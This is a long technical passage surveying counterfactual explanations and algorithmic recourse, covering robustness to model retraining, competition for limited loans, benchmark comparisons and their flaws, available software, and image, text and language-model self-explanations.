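ROAR guards against models with similar weights, but two neural networks can have very different weights and still behave almost identically. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) therefore concentrates on the models that are more likely to occur in practice. Its T-Rex algorithms look for counterfactuals with high Stability, a measure calculated from the current model. Under the paper's assumptions, these counterfactuals will probably remain valid after the model changes, but the assumptions may not fit every model or dataset. Calculating Stability is also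 slow because it requires estimating how steeply the model's output can change around the counterfactual, and the more practical version of the measure lacks the same guarantee.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, searches for one action, within a fixed limit on effort, that would lead to a favorable decision from every model in a list of competing models, which can be of different types. The program, ORPM, first weights all the models equally and finds the action with the best weighted average result. It then increases the weight of the models for which this action works least well and repeats the search, usually 200 times, so a model that keeps producing an unfavorable decision has more and more influence on the advice.

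He also measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models than one. These results are for the German credit data with an effort limit of 2, and cover people whom at least half of the models had refused:

| Competing models | Success with one model, on average | Success with every model, using different actions | Success with every model, using one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
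| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% |

With linear models, most of the loss occurred because the person could not satisfy at least one of the models within the effort limit. With trees, nearly everyone could satisfy each model separately, but the models required different changes. ORPM came within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible result in both cases. Raising the effort limit to 5 brought its success rate to over 98% for both kinds of model.

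A list of models can't include the one the bank will train next year, so a change that satisfies every listed model may still fail later. Jabbari tested this by drawing 50 new models. In one experiment with neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, 92% of people had a change that satisfied all 12 listed networks, but the smallest such change satisfied all 50 new networks for none of them. A program that instead sought the largest margin past the boundary within the same effort limit also satisfied the listed networks for 92% of people, and it satisfied all the new ones for 90%.

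ORPM can also fail this test. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it satisfied all 24 listed linear models for everyone, but there was nobody for whom it satisfied all 50 new ones. A rival method, ElliCE, satisfied the new models for 99% of people. The test favoured ElliCE because Jabbari drew the new models from the mathematical region that ElliCE is designed to cover. Even so, ORPM did at least as well on four of the six datasets.

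The extra effort also affects some groups more than others. With 12 decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit data, borrowers under 40 succeeded less often than older ones, by 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and 29.5 points when one action had to work for all 12.

### When people's actions change the model

All these methods treat changes to the model as independent of the advice. But if many people follow the same advice and the bank retrains its model on their records, the advice can change the model.

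*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* defines advice as performatively valid if the best model trained after people have acted still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Advice to polish a GitHub profile fails this test because, if enough applicants use tools that add entries automatically, GitHub activity stops predicting programming skill and the employer's next model no longer uses it.

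Such activity is an effect of skill, not a cause. The paper proves that when no hidden factor affects several variables at once, performative validity can fail only if people act directly on effects, or if effects influence who gets advice and what it recommends.

The second problem can undermine even advice that makes people better qualified. In the paper's example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. It also accepts applicants without a degree if they are active on GitHub, because in this group the active people are exactly the qualified ones. Everyone else gets the advice to earn a degree. They do, but only 18% of them become qualified, because the model had already accepted the most able people without degrees. If these new degree-holders supply a fifth of the data for the next model, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to about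 43%. The next model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start.

Advice to act only on causes is safe if either of two further assumptions holds. The first is that the unrecorded influences on a person are randomly drawn again after she acts. For example, a patient's mood might depend on the weather on the day of an assessment. The second is that the records from before and after she acts contain the same information about those influences, which is true for many simple equations.

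In simulations, the paper compares ordinary counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, which recommends only actions that raise the chance of a good real outcome. A third of the data for the updated model came from people who had followed the advice. In a college admissions example based on real data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the first two methods dropped by nearly 80%. The acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice held in every setting. The size of the drop depends on the simulation's design, because the researchers made the effects of the outcome easier to change than its causes, which led the first two methods to target the effects. The drop would be smaller if applicants found it easier to improve than to raise their predicted chances without improving.

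### Competition for limited places

A bank with a fixed amount to lend may have to refuse people who followed its advice, even if it never retrains the model. Suppose it can make four loans and gives them to applicants who score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It tells three refused applicants to raise their scores to 0, and all three do. The four loans still go to the same people. If the bank had told them to aim for 0.4 and they had all reached it, two of the three would have got loans, the third would have been refused despite the effort, and the people with 0.3 and 0.1 would have lost their loans.

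Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulates this on four real and two artificial datasets. The scoring model stays fixed, but after people act, the lender moves the threshold to keep accepting the same share of applicants, 40% by default. His program chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. It minimises C − λV, where C is the average effort of the people initially refused and V is the share of them eventually accepted.

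Following advice aimed at the original threshold took effort but achieved hardly more than doing nothing. Higher targets worked better. On American census data, with a generous effort limit of 1.5, targets tailored to each person led to acceptance for 51.4% of those initially refused, at an average effort of 1.11. A single target for everyone was about as successful, with an average effort of only 0.61. In other tests, tailored targets had the highest success rates but again required more effort.

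These successes displaced other applicants. With 40% of applicants accepted and 60% refused, a success rate of 51.4% means that newcomers took about 31 of every 40 places, so roughly three-quarters of the people originally due to be accepted must have lost out. Jabbari acknowledges that they may lose access, but his formula doesn't count their loss.

That outcome is good if, as he assumes, a person's new record reflects her real qualification as well as the old one did, because places then move to better-qualified people. But if applicants have only learned to look better, they displace people who were more likely to repay. He also assumes that each person tries only once and that those already above the threshold do nothing, though they might work to keep their places.

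The people who were refused also did not gain equally. In one experiment on the Adult income data, the program advised 84% of the eligible men but only 67% of the eligible women. Men's acceptance rate rose by 23 percentage points and women's by 11. Still, advising fewer people can reduce wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4% but more than doubled the effort spent on failed attempts.

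Applicants could also spread themselves across lenders. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) imagine a central planner who knows how much effort each applicant would need at each lender and how many people each lender can accept. The planner matches them to maximise the sum of exp(−γ × effort), where γ is a chosen constant. Suppose Ann needs an effort of 2 at the first bank and 3 at the second, Beth needs 2.5 and 5, and each bank has one place. Both would choose the first bank. With γ at 0.1, the planner sends Ann to the second bank, for a total effort of 5.5. With γ at 1, it sends Beth there, for a total of 7, because reducing Ann's effort from 3 to 2 now adds more to the sum than raising Beth's from 2.5 to 5 takes away. The paper also offers a version that gives priority to the worst-off. Both versions need a planner, which competing banks don't have, and few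 banks would let one decide which customers they get.

### A promise instead of a margin

Most of these remedies ask the applicant to do more in case the bank changes how it decides. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a stated period. It might agree to approve the loan if she applies again within two years with an income of at least £56,000, no more debt than now and no further missed payments. Upadhyay and colleagues come close to this idea when they write that a lender must be able to honour its advice and approve anyone who fully carries it out. But they try to do this by making the advice robust, which leaves the extra work with the applicant.

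The best argument for a promise is that the bank controls when and how it retrains its model, while the applicant can't see it happening. A margin makes every applicant work harder to guard against a change that may never happen, and it still fails if the change is bigger than expected. With a promise, £56,000 is enough. The bank doesn't have to predict its future models, only keep the old one or a record of what it told her. It would also have a reason to avoid advice that people could follow without becoming more likely to repay, since it would have to lend to them.

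The bank objects that it may learn something important in those two years. If the new model is better, a score of −0.2 means she is a slightly worse risk than the bank now accepts, and a recession could make her a much worse one. Lending to her could then harm her as well as the bank. If the number of loans is limited, each promise also takes one from a later applicant who may have a better record, so the bank could safely promise only as many loans as it expects to have available.

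These objections are reasons to limit a promise more than to refuse one. In the invented case, the new model requires only £4,000 more income, a difference that a bank could plausibly accept for two years. The bank could limit its promises to changes that make repayment more likely, and state in advance which events would cancel a promise. A promise wouldn't help her if her pay were £55,000, so she would still need a small margin for her own errors. She can judge that risk better than she can predict the constant in the bank's next model.

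## Comparing methods and choosing a tool

Most test results come from researchers who compared their own method with older ones, on data and settings they chose themselves. A bank choosing a tool needs tests that run every method on the same models and the same rejected applicants. Several groups have built such benchmarks. Recourse Bench, which Ahmed and colleagues released in June 2026, covers the most methods, but its scores are easy to misread without knowing how they are calculated.

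### The measures and what they miss

Let x be a person's record, x′ the altered record, f the model, y* the wanted decision and N the number of people:

| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*] | Higher |
| Proximity | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₂ | Lower |
| Sparsity | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₀ | Lower |
| Plausibility | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − zᵢⱼ‖₂ | Lower |
| Diversity | 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ over all pairs | Higher |
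| Future validity | (1/N) Σ 1[f_now(x′ᵢ) = y* and f_later(x′ᵢ) = y*] | Higher |
| Run time | Σ tᵢ | Lower |

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance, and ‖·‖₀ is the number of columns that changed. The z's are the k training records nearest to the altered one. The published results use k = 5. The c's are the m valid options that one person receives, and t is the time each person's search takes.

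Validity doesn't measure the size of a change, so an explanation that raises the loan applicant's income to £1 million would count as a success. Average proximity can also mislead, because the published figures are consistent only if the averages for proximity and sparsity exclude everyone for whom the method failed. Suppose one refused applicant was nearly approved and needs a change of 0.5 units, while another needs 3.25. A program that finds a change only for the first applicant has an average distance of 0.5, while a program that finds changes for both has a worse average, about 1.9, even though it helps more people.

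Proximity and sparsity also depend on how a programmer encodes the data. Ahmed and colleagues rescale numbers to between 0 and 1 and give every category its own column. Switching from renting to owning then changes two columns, which counts as two changes and a distance of 1.41. Moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest counts as one change and a distance of 1.

The plausibility formula measures how close a counterfactual is to existing records of any kind, including those of people the model refused. Methods that barely change a record therefore score well, because the altered record is still close to the original. The formula also doesn't detect impossible values such as 0.01 missed payments, because 0.01 is very close to 0.

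Like the variety term in DiCE's formula, the diversity measure rises when the options include an unrealistic one, such as a loan applicant having an income of £200,000. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also report how far the options are from the person's own record.

### Results from Recourse Bench

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Give Me Some Credit and Boston house prices. They turned the house prices into a yes-or-no prediction. The models were a linear model, a neural network with two hidden layers, a random forest, and a Bayesian network that averages up to 20 versions of itself. This gave about 200 combinations, with at most 50 refused people in each.

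In the published results, the random forest appears only with Feature Tweak, and the Bayesian network only with CLUE, a method that looks for changes that would make the model more certain. The other 25 methods share the linear model and the ordinary network. These are some of the COMPAS results:

| Method | Valid, linear model | Valid, network | Average distance, network | Columns changed (of 7), network | Total seconds, network |
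|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 100% | 74% | 0.07 | 1.0 | 40 |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 1.2 | 255 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| FACE | 96% | 84% | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| REVISE | 100% | 70% | 0.33 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| ROAR | 100% | 88% | 0.37 | 7.0 | 28 |
| PROBE | 100% | 68% | 0.09 | 2.1 | 675 |
| LARR | 100% | 0% | – | – | 0.6 |

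Success on a linear model is a poor guide to success on a neural network. LARR, a robust method that fits a linear approximation around each person, succeeded for everyone on the linear model but for nobody on the network. Gradient search has the smallest average distance on the network, but that average covers only the 37 of 50 people for whom it found an answer, and the other 13 may have needed the biggest changes.

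Feature Tweak succeeded for everyone on all four datasets and made small changes, but it took more than 11 hours for at most 50 people in the credit data. CLUE wasn't built to change decisions, so its low validity, which ranged from 10% to 50%, is a less serious weakness than it would otherwise be.

Four of the 25 methods could also supply several options. On a network trained on German credit data, DiCE's options were all valid and averaged 1.07 units apart, but it took 438 seconds. Diverse Dist., which picks real cases that differ from one another, took 1.2 seconds, and its options were also valid but only 0.26 units apart. All the options from both methods counted as unique, because even a tiny difference is enough.

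### Changes to fixed variables

ROAR's figure of 7.0 columns means that it changed every column in the COMPAS data for every person it helped, including age group, race and sex, which Ahmed and colleagues list as immutable. Recourse Bench doesn't score this fault. Ahmed and colleagues also contradict their own setup in their discussion, where they describe all seven columns as actionable. ROAR also changed all 20 columns in the credit data and all 51 in Adult. Some of these changes may be tiny, but a bank would have to remove them and check whether the remaining advice still worked.

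*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), an older benchmark of 11 methods, counts such violations directly. For a neural network trained on Adult, the average number of broken constraints per person was 0.09 for Growing Spheres, 0.17 for DiCE, 0.83 for gradient search, 1.33 for REVISE and more than 1.4 for FACE. FACE is supposed to remove forbidden routes, but the version in CARLA supports this only for yes-or-no variables. The available code for a method can therefore provide less control than its published description suggests.

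### Run times that disagree

Ahmed and colleagues write that gradient search consistently takes less than a second. This is true per person, since their results show totals for 50 people of 40 seconds on the COMPAS network and 38 on the credit network. But they compare it with totals of hundreds of seconds for DiCE and PROBE, which took about 5 and 13 seconds per person, respectively.

DiCE was faster than gradient search in CARLA but slower in Recourse Bench. On CARLA's Adult network, DiCE took 0.13 seconds per person and gradient search took 15.7. On the Adult network in Recourse Bench, DiCE took 5.3 seconds and gradient search took 0.16. Differences in hardware can't explain the reversal. The more likely causes are differences in the code and in when each program stops searching, so a bank should time the exact version it plans to use.

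### Future validity

To test whether advice lasts, Ahmed and colleagues generated it for a model trained on the German credit data, then checked it against a second model trained on South German Credit, a corrected edition of the same data. They define future validity in words as the share of originally successful answers that remain valid. Their figures, however, divide by everyone tested, so they also penalise a method for people it never helped. The last column below divides by the successful answers instead:

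| Method, on the network | Valid now | Valid now and later | Share of valid answers that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| T-Rex | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |

PROBE has the lowest published figure, but APAS's advice was the least likely to last. PROBE was also at a disadvantage because it guards against a person's own errors, not against a new model, and because Ahmed and colleagues used its published setting, which allows a 35% failure rate.

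LARR's perfect score calls for some caution because the same method helped nobody on the COMPAS network. The results on future validity also don't include distances, so LARR's advice may have required very large changes. They come from a single later model, so they can't show how advice would fare after a different kind of change.

Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025), in *RobustX*, measure robustness another way, by checking whether an answer would survive every change to the weights within a small limit. In their example, 102 cases from a dataset of radar signals, the results were:

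| Method | Average distance | Robust answers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE (closest counterfactual) | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 |
| Nearest real case | 5.76 | 52% | 0.2 |
| MCER | 4.84 | 65% | 138 |
| RNCE | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 |
| ProPlace | 6.02 | 100% | 13 |
| STCE | 7.30 | 100% | 40 |

None of the closest counterfactuals was robust, as expected, since they sit on the decision boundary. RNCE's counterfactuals were all robust. They were twice as far from the original input as the closest counterfactuals, but only about 5% further than the nearest real case. A bank that already uses only realistic counterfactuals might therefore get robust ones with little extra distance, though this is one small example on data unrelated to lending.

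### Whether the results can be reproduced

A benchmark can treat a method unfairly if its version of the code is faulty. Ahmed and colleagues therefore extracted the main claims from the original papers and tried to reproduce the supporting results. A number passed if it was within 15% of the original. They also calculated

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s/|m|

where n is the number of measurements, s their standard deviation and m their mean. In one comparison for APAS, the original value was 0.093 and the new one 0.068, which gives a CV* of 0.247. If one of the two numbers is 0, CV* is always 1.591, and this is the worst value recorded for five of the methods.

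Across the 15 methods with numbers to compare, 517 of 725 checks passed, or 71%. The rates varied widely:

| Method | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 |
| APAS | 57 of 58 |
| ProPlace | 18 of 20 |
| PROBE | 26 of 36 |
| T-Rex | 16 of 24 |
| ROAR | 36 of 72 |
| Diverse Dist. | 57 of 132 |
| Growing Spheres | 1 of 4 |

ROAR's validity figures mostly matched, but its effort figures often didn't. Only APAS, ProPlace and CFVAE (an autoencoder trained to respect causal constraints) had every tested claim fully confirmed.

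The other 12 methods include gradient search, DiCE, FACE, REVISE and C-CHVAE, which are among the best known. Ahmed and colleagues had no comparable figures for these methods and relied on narrower checks, some on invented data. For example, they did not reproduce the law-school or diabetes results of Wachter and colleagues.

Passing these checks shows that the code works as originally reported, but not that the method works elsewhere. CFVAE passed all of them but succeeded for only 38% of people on the COMPAS network. APAS failed one of 58 checks and gave the least durable advice in the German test.

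Even the 38% is doubtful, because when Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS tests with four random selections of people, CFVAE's validity on the network averaged 77%. Gradient search averaged 87.5%, against 74% in the main results, and DiCE's average distance on the linear model was 1.25, against 0.35. Ahmed and colleagues describe the variation as minor, which is true within the four repetitions but not between them and the main results. Chance could explain part of the gap for gradient search, since a 74% success rate among 50 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But it can't plausibly explain why DiCE's distance more than tripled, so something else about the tests probably differed.

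### A second opinion on plausibility

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compare 14 methods on 18 datasets. They repeat the tests on five splits of each dataset, so their results depend less on one selection of people. Like Ahmed and colleagues, they find no method that is best at everything. For instance, DiCE changed the fewest variables, while CADEX made the smallest changes.

The two benchmarks give conflicting assessments of C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space for realistic answers. Furman and colleagues rate its answers among the most plausible and warn that gradient search may produce answers where records are sparse. In Recourse Bench, C-CHVAE's answers for the Adult network were on average 1.82 units from the nearest records, compared with 0.41 for gradient search.

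The measures differ, which probably explains much of this. Furman and colleagues train a separate model to estimate how common each combination of values is among people who get the wanted decision. Staying close to a refused person's record doesn't improve the score on that measure, but it does on the one Ahmed and colleagues use. For advice, the estimate is closer to what a bank wants to know, but it depends on another model being right.

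### Software

DiCE is probably the easiest place to start for a bank that works in Python. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *dice-ml* page is 0.12, released in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Version 0.5 added support for models built with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and for predicting numbers as well as categories, according to the release notes in *github interpretml/DiCE v0.5*. It also added random, genetic and nearest-case searches, which don't need the model's gradients. Users can adjust the limits on variables and the weight given to variety, according to PyPI's *dice-ml* page.

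Alibi, a toolkit from the company Seldon, offers a wider range of explanations. According to Seldon's *Introduction*, all its counterfactual methods are for classification. Two accept only numerical tables and images, and need a model whose slopes a program can calculate or estimate. The method based on reinforcement learning works with any classifier and also accepts categorical data. The licence may be a bigger obstacle than these technical limits. Seldon's *v0.9.6 (2024-04-18)* (2024) records a switch in January 2024 from the open-source Apache licence to the Business Source License 1.1, which normally restricts commercial use in production. A bank should read its terms before building on Alibi.

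CARLA is better suited to repeating old experiments. Version 0.0.5, described on its PyPI page, has an MIT licence but requires Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2023. Many of CARLA's methods work with only one or two of the four machine-learning libraries it supports.

RobustX has nine robust methods and four ordinary ones, and accepts models from scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. Recourse Bench and CEL are also available as Python packages. Recourse Bench doesn't yet include methods that need a causal model. CEL also covers models that predict numbers. Researchers who use Julia can use CounterfactualExplanations.jl, but moving between languages is awkward. Ahmed and colleagues couldn't run the original Julia code for two methods in their system, so they tested rewritten versions on small artificial examples.

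It is hard to show that refused applicants receive explanations from these packages. Klaise and colleagues (2021) write in *Alibi Explain* that Alibi "aims to be a production-ready toolkit" and connects to systems for running models commercially, but this is a design goal rather than evidence of use. Download counts aren't good evidence either, because they include automated installations by software tests. None of the benchmarks tracks what happened to real people who acted on an explanation and applied again.

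A bank considering a commercial platform should therefore ask the seller for evidence from a working decision system showing how many people received an explanation, how many got none, and how many were approved after following the advice. It should also ask which search method the platform uses and whether it enforces fixed variables strictly.

### Making the choice

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tool. On the four datasets in Recourse Bench, the neural network was only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the linear model. A bank that chooses the linear model gives up that much accuracy but gets the guarantees of an integer programme.

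Keeping the network and running the integer programme on a linear approximation of it doesn't give the same benefit. When Pawelczyk and colleagues tried this in CARLA, it succeeded for 28% of people in the Adult data and 7% in Give Me Some Credit.

These are reasonable starting points for different situations:

| Access to the model | Data | Guarantee needed | Time per person | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
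| All weights of a linear model | Numbers and categories | Cheapest permitted change, or proof that none works | Under a second | Integer programme |
| All of a small forest or network | Numbers and categories | Close to the smallest change | Seconds to hours | MACE |
| Slopes of a neural network | Mostly numbers | None | About a second | Gradient search from several starting points |
| Weights of a network the bank will retrain | Mostly numbers | Survives small changes in the weights | Under a second | RNCE |
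| Unlimited queries | Numbers and categories | None | Under a second for one answer, longer for several | Growing Spheres for one answer, DiCE for several |
| A web form | Numbers and categories | None | Minutes, by hand | Change one variable at a time, then pairs |
| Past records and their decisions | Numbers and categories | The answer is a real case | Seconds | FACE, or the nearest approved case |
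| Slopes and past records, with thousands of refusals a day | Numbers and categories | None | A fraction of a second | FCx, with a slower search for its failures |
| Queries or slopes | Images | None | Depends on the model | Alibi's image methods |

The bank should then test two or three programs on several hundred of its own refused applicants instead of 50. It should run every answer through the live model, reject any that changes a fixed variable, and count each person without a usable answer as a failure. If a program fails for a quarter of the applicants, the bank needs another way to explain those refusals.

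## Decisions based on images, text and language models

Almost all the tools compared so far change named entries in a table, such as income or debt, but a photograph has no such entries. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which is meaningful on its own. A search that changes pixels freely will often return an adversarial example. Someone therefore has to find larger patterns that people can recognise, or train a program to learn them.

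### Learning what an image classifier responds to

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, an early system that learns such variables from the classifier it explains. StylEx is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator builds each image from a list of numbers called style coordinates. The method has five steps:

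1. An encoder converts a real image into numbers that determine its style coordinates, and the generator rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises differences between the two images.
2. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the image, which ties the coordinates to the decision.
3. Another penalty applies if the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt image.
4. After training, a program shifts one coordinate at a time, runs the classifier on the new images and keeps the coordinates that move its output most.
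5. People compare images from before and after each shift, and name what changed.

The penalty in the third step is D_KL[C(x′)‖C(x)], where C(x) and C(x′) are the classifier's probabilities for the original and rebuilt images. It is 0 if the probabilities match and about 0.31 if a 90% probability of disease drops to 60%. Without this penalty, the generator could rebuild a medical scan well overall but leave out the small lesion that the classifier depends on, and no later search could find the lesion.

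The coordinates' names are human judgements. If one coordinate changes both the lighting and the shape of a mouth, people may name it after the mouth when the classifier is responding to the lighting.

### Editing photographs with diffusion models

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the photograph and then removes it in steps. At each step, it also adjusts the image slightly to raise the classifier's probability for the wanted answer. According to *FiRe* (2026), a method called DiME introduced this approach.

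A classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable directions when the image is noisy. Some later methods estimate the clean image at each step and use that instead, which is faster, but errors in the estimate can make the directions unstable. The edits can also spread to parts of the picture unrelated to the decision. One remedy confines them to a fixed region, but this may be the wrong region as the image changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to update the region during the edit.

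Diffusion doesn't automatically rule out adversarial changes. A method called ACE filters the classifier's gradients through the noising and denoising process. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains how classifiers sort images of documents, describes another method, which combines the classifier's gradients with those of a second classifier trained to resist such changes.

The resulting pictures can reveal faults that a list of pixels would hide. In an example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a classifier stops labelling a person as blond if the program darkens the hair or adds a beard. A reviewer would learn more from the second change, because a beard doesn't affect hair colour. The classifier probably learned to associate beards with not being blond because few of the bearded people in the training photographs were blond.

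It is harder to say how well current methods work for the people who look at the images. According to the same paper, evaluations have concentrated on how small the edits are and how realistic the images look. An image can score well on both and still mislead. If an edit slightly alters the hair, the jaw and the background, a viewer has to guess which of these changes affected the decision.

Naming the variables before making the edit is one way to avoid the guessing. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a classifier into the diffusion model and make it work through named concepts, which users can switch on or off. This also removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images. But an organisation that already uses another classifier would have to show that the two make similar decisions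 before relying on these images to explain its own decisions.

### Small edits to text

Words are easier for people to interpret than pixels, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) presented an early method for finding small edits that change a text classifier's prediction. The method blanks out the words that most affect the classifier's output, has a language model fill the gaps, and searches for the smallest such edit that changes the prediction. Polyjuice, a 2021 system by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, uses a language model to write many varied versions of a sentence, for example by negating it. A user can then run the classifier on each version and keep those that change its prediction.

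Suppose a job applicant writes, "I ran a team of six for two years. I have not used Python at work." The employer's classifier rejects her, but would accept her after any of the edits below. Closeness here is 1 minus the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the longer text:

| Edit | Word edits | Closeness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ran" becomes "led" | 1 | 0.94 | Unchanged |
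| "not" disappears | 1 | 0.94 | Reversed |
| "not" becomes "expert" | 1 | 0.94 | None ("I have expert used Python") |
| The second sentence becomes "I am an expert Python user" | 5 | 0.69 | Changed |

The first edit changes the decision without changing any fact about her. It shows that the classifier depends on her choice of verb, which gives her a reason to contest the rejection. The second edit changes just as little text, but it adds experience she doesn't have.

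The last two edits show that a fluent edit may have to be larger. A search for the fewest word changes may return broken English, which may change the classifier's decision only because it resembles nothing in the training data. Turning it into a sentence that someone would write takes five changes instead of one. A program that rewards fluency will therefore tend to change more of the text, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered.

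### Asking a language model what would change its answer

A large language model can make a decision and, when asked, write a counterfactual explanation of it. An employer might give the model the application above, get a rejection, and ask what would have led to an acceptance. The answer will usually be fluent and specific, but to find out whether it is true, the employer has to make the stated change and submit the new application to the model.

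Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. One of their six datasets contains hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and another asks whether a person described in census data earns more than $50,000. These are the results for six of the models on those two tasks, with the amount of editing in the changes that worked:

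| Model | Hypothetical decisions: changes that worked | Text edited | Income: changes that worked | Text edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 61% | 6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral 24B | 84% | 14% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 23% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84% | 30% | 34% | 12% |

The seventh model, Gemma 2 9B, rarely produced a usable answer on either task. In the results reported by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model in a family had the higher success rate in 12 of 18 comparisons across the six datasets, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

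The model has to be rerun on the altered input in a new conversation. When the researchers asked models to alter school maths problems to produce a chosen answer, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time. When they left the earlier conversation in place, Mistral 24B's success rate rose from 0% to 86%. The model could see which answer it was supposed to reach, so the test no longer measured how it would treat the altered problem on its own.

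### Changes that work and changes that are small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the changes that models state are small as well as valid, using three simple prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four variables, so they could run each model on every possible combination and find the smallest change that would have flipped its answer. They first asked for any change that would flip the answer, and then, in a separate conversation, for the smallest one. The overshoot is how much further a successful change went than necessary, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. These are the results for whether a house costs more than $1.5 million:

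| Model | Any change: worked | Overshoot | Smallest change: worked | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 0.35 | 13% | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.01 |

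When free to choose any change, the models made much larger changes than necessary. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest house in the data (10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors) in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made one too small to alter the outcome. Their success rates on this request ranged from 10% to 67% over the three tasks, and on average they found an exact smallest change only 15% of the time.

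Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers, which could have left the models without a clear boundary, did not explain most of the failures by Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91% of the model's failed changes failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic was not always the cause either, since o3 was right every time it was asked which of four houses was closest to a given one.

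The most likely remaining cause is that the models can't predict their own answers. None of the 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read considered what DeepSeek-R1 70B itself would answer, and they often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. When the researchers gave the model a six-step plan that required such predictions, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Their tasks are far simpler than real applications, so the results are probably too favourable. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

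### The effect of model size

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The changes that the models said would alter their judgments did so in 3% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request. On film reviews, the average success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen.

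Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. This is compatible with the newer results from Kalyvas and colleagues, who tested models from 1 billion parameters up and saw most of the improvement below 27 billion, the size of the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested. The newer experiment also differed in measuring how much of the original text the edits preserved, rather than whether a smaller edit would have worked.

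Kalyvas and colleagues also tested whether it helps to make a model list the words behind its answer and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence. Averaged over all settings, edits worked 62% of the time after a plain request, 63% after the list of words, and 65% when the model made its decision and wrote the edit in one conversation. The paper's conclusion that the list lowered the success rate is therefore too strong, although it holds for the two largest Qwen models on both tasks. On film reviews, Qwen 72B dropped from 94% to 83%, so a more convincing edit can be a less accurate account of the model.

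### Validity as a rate

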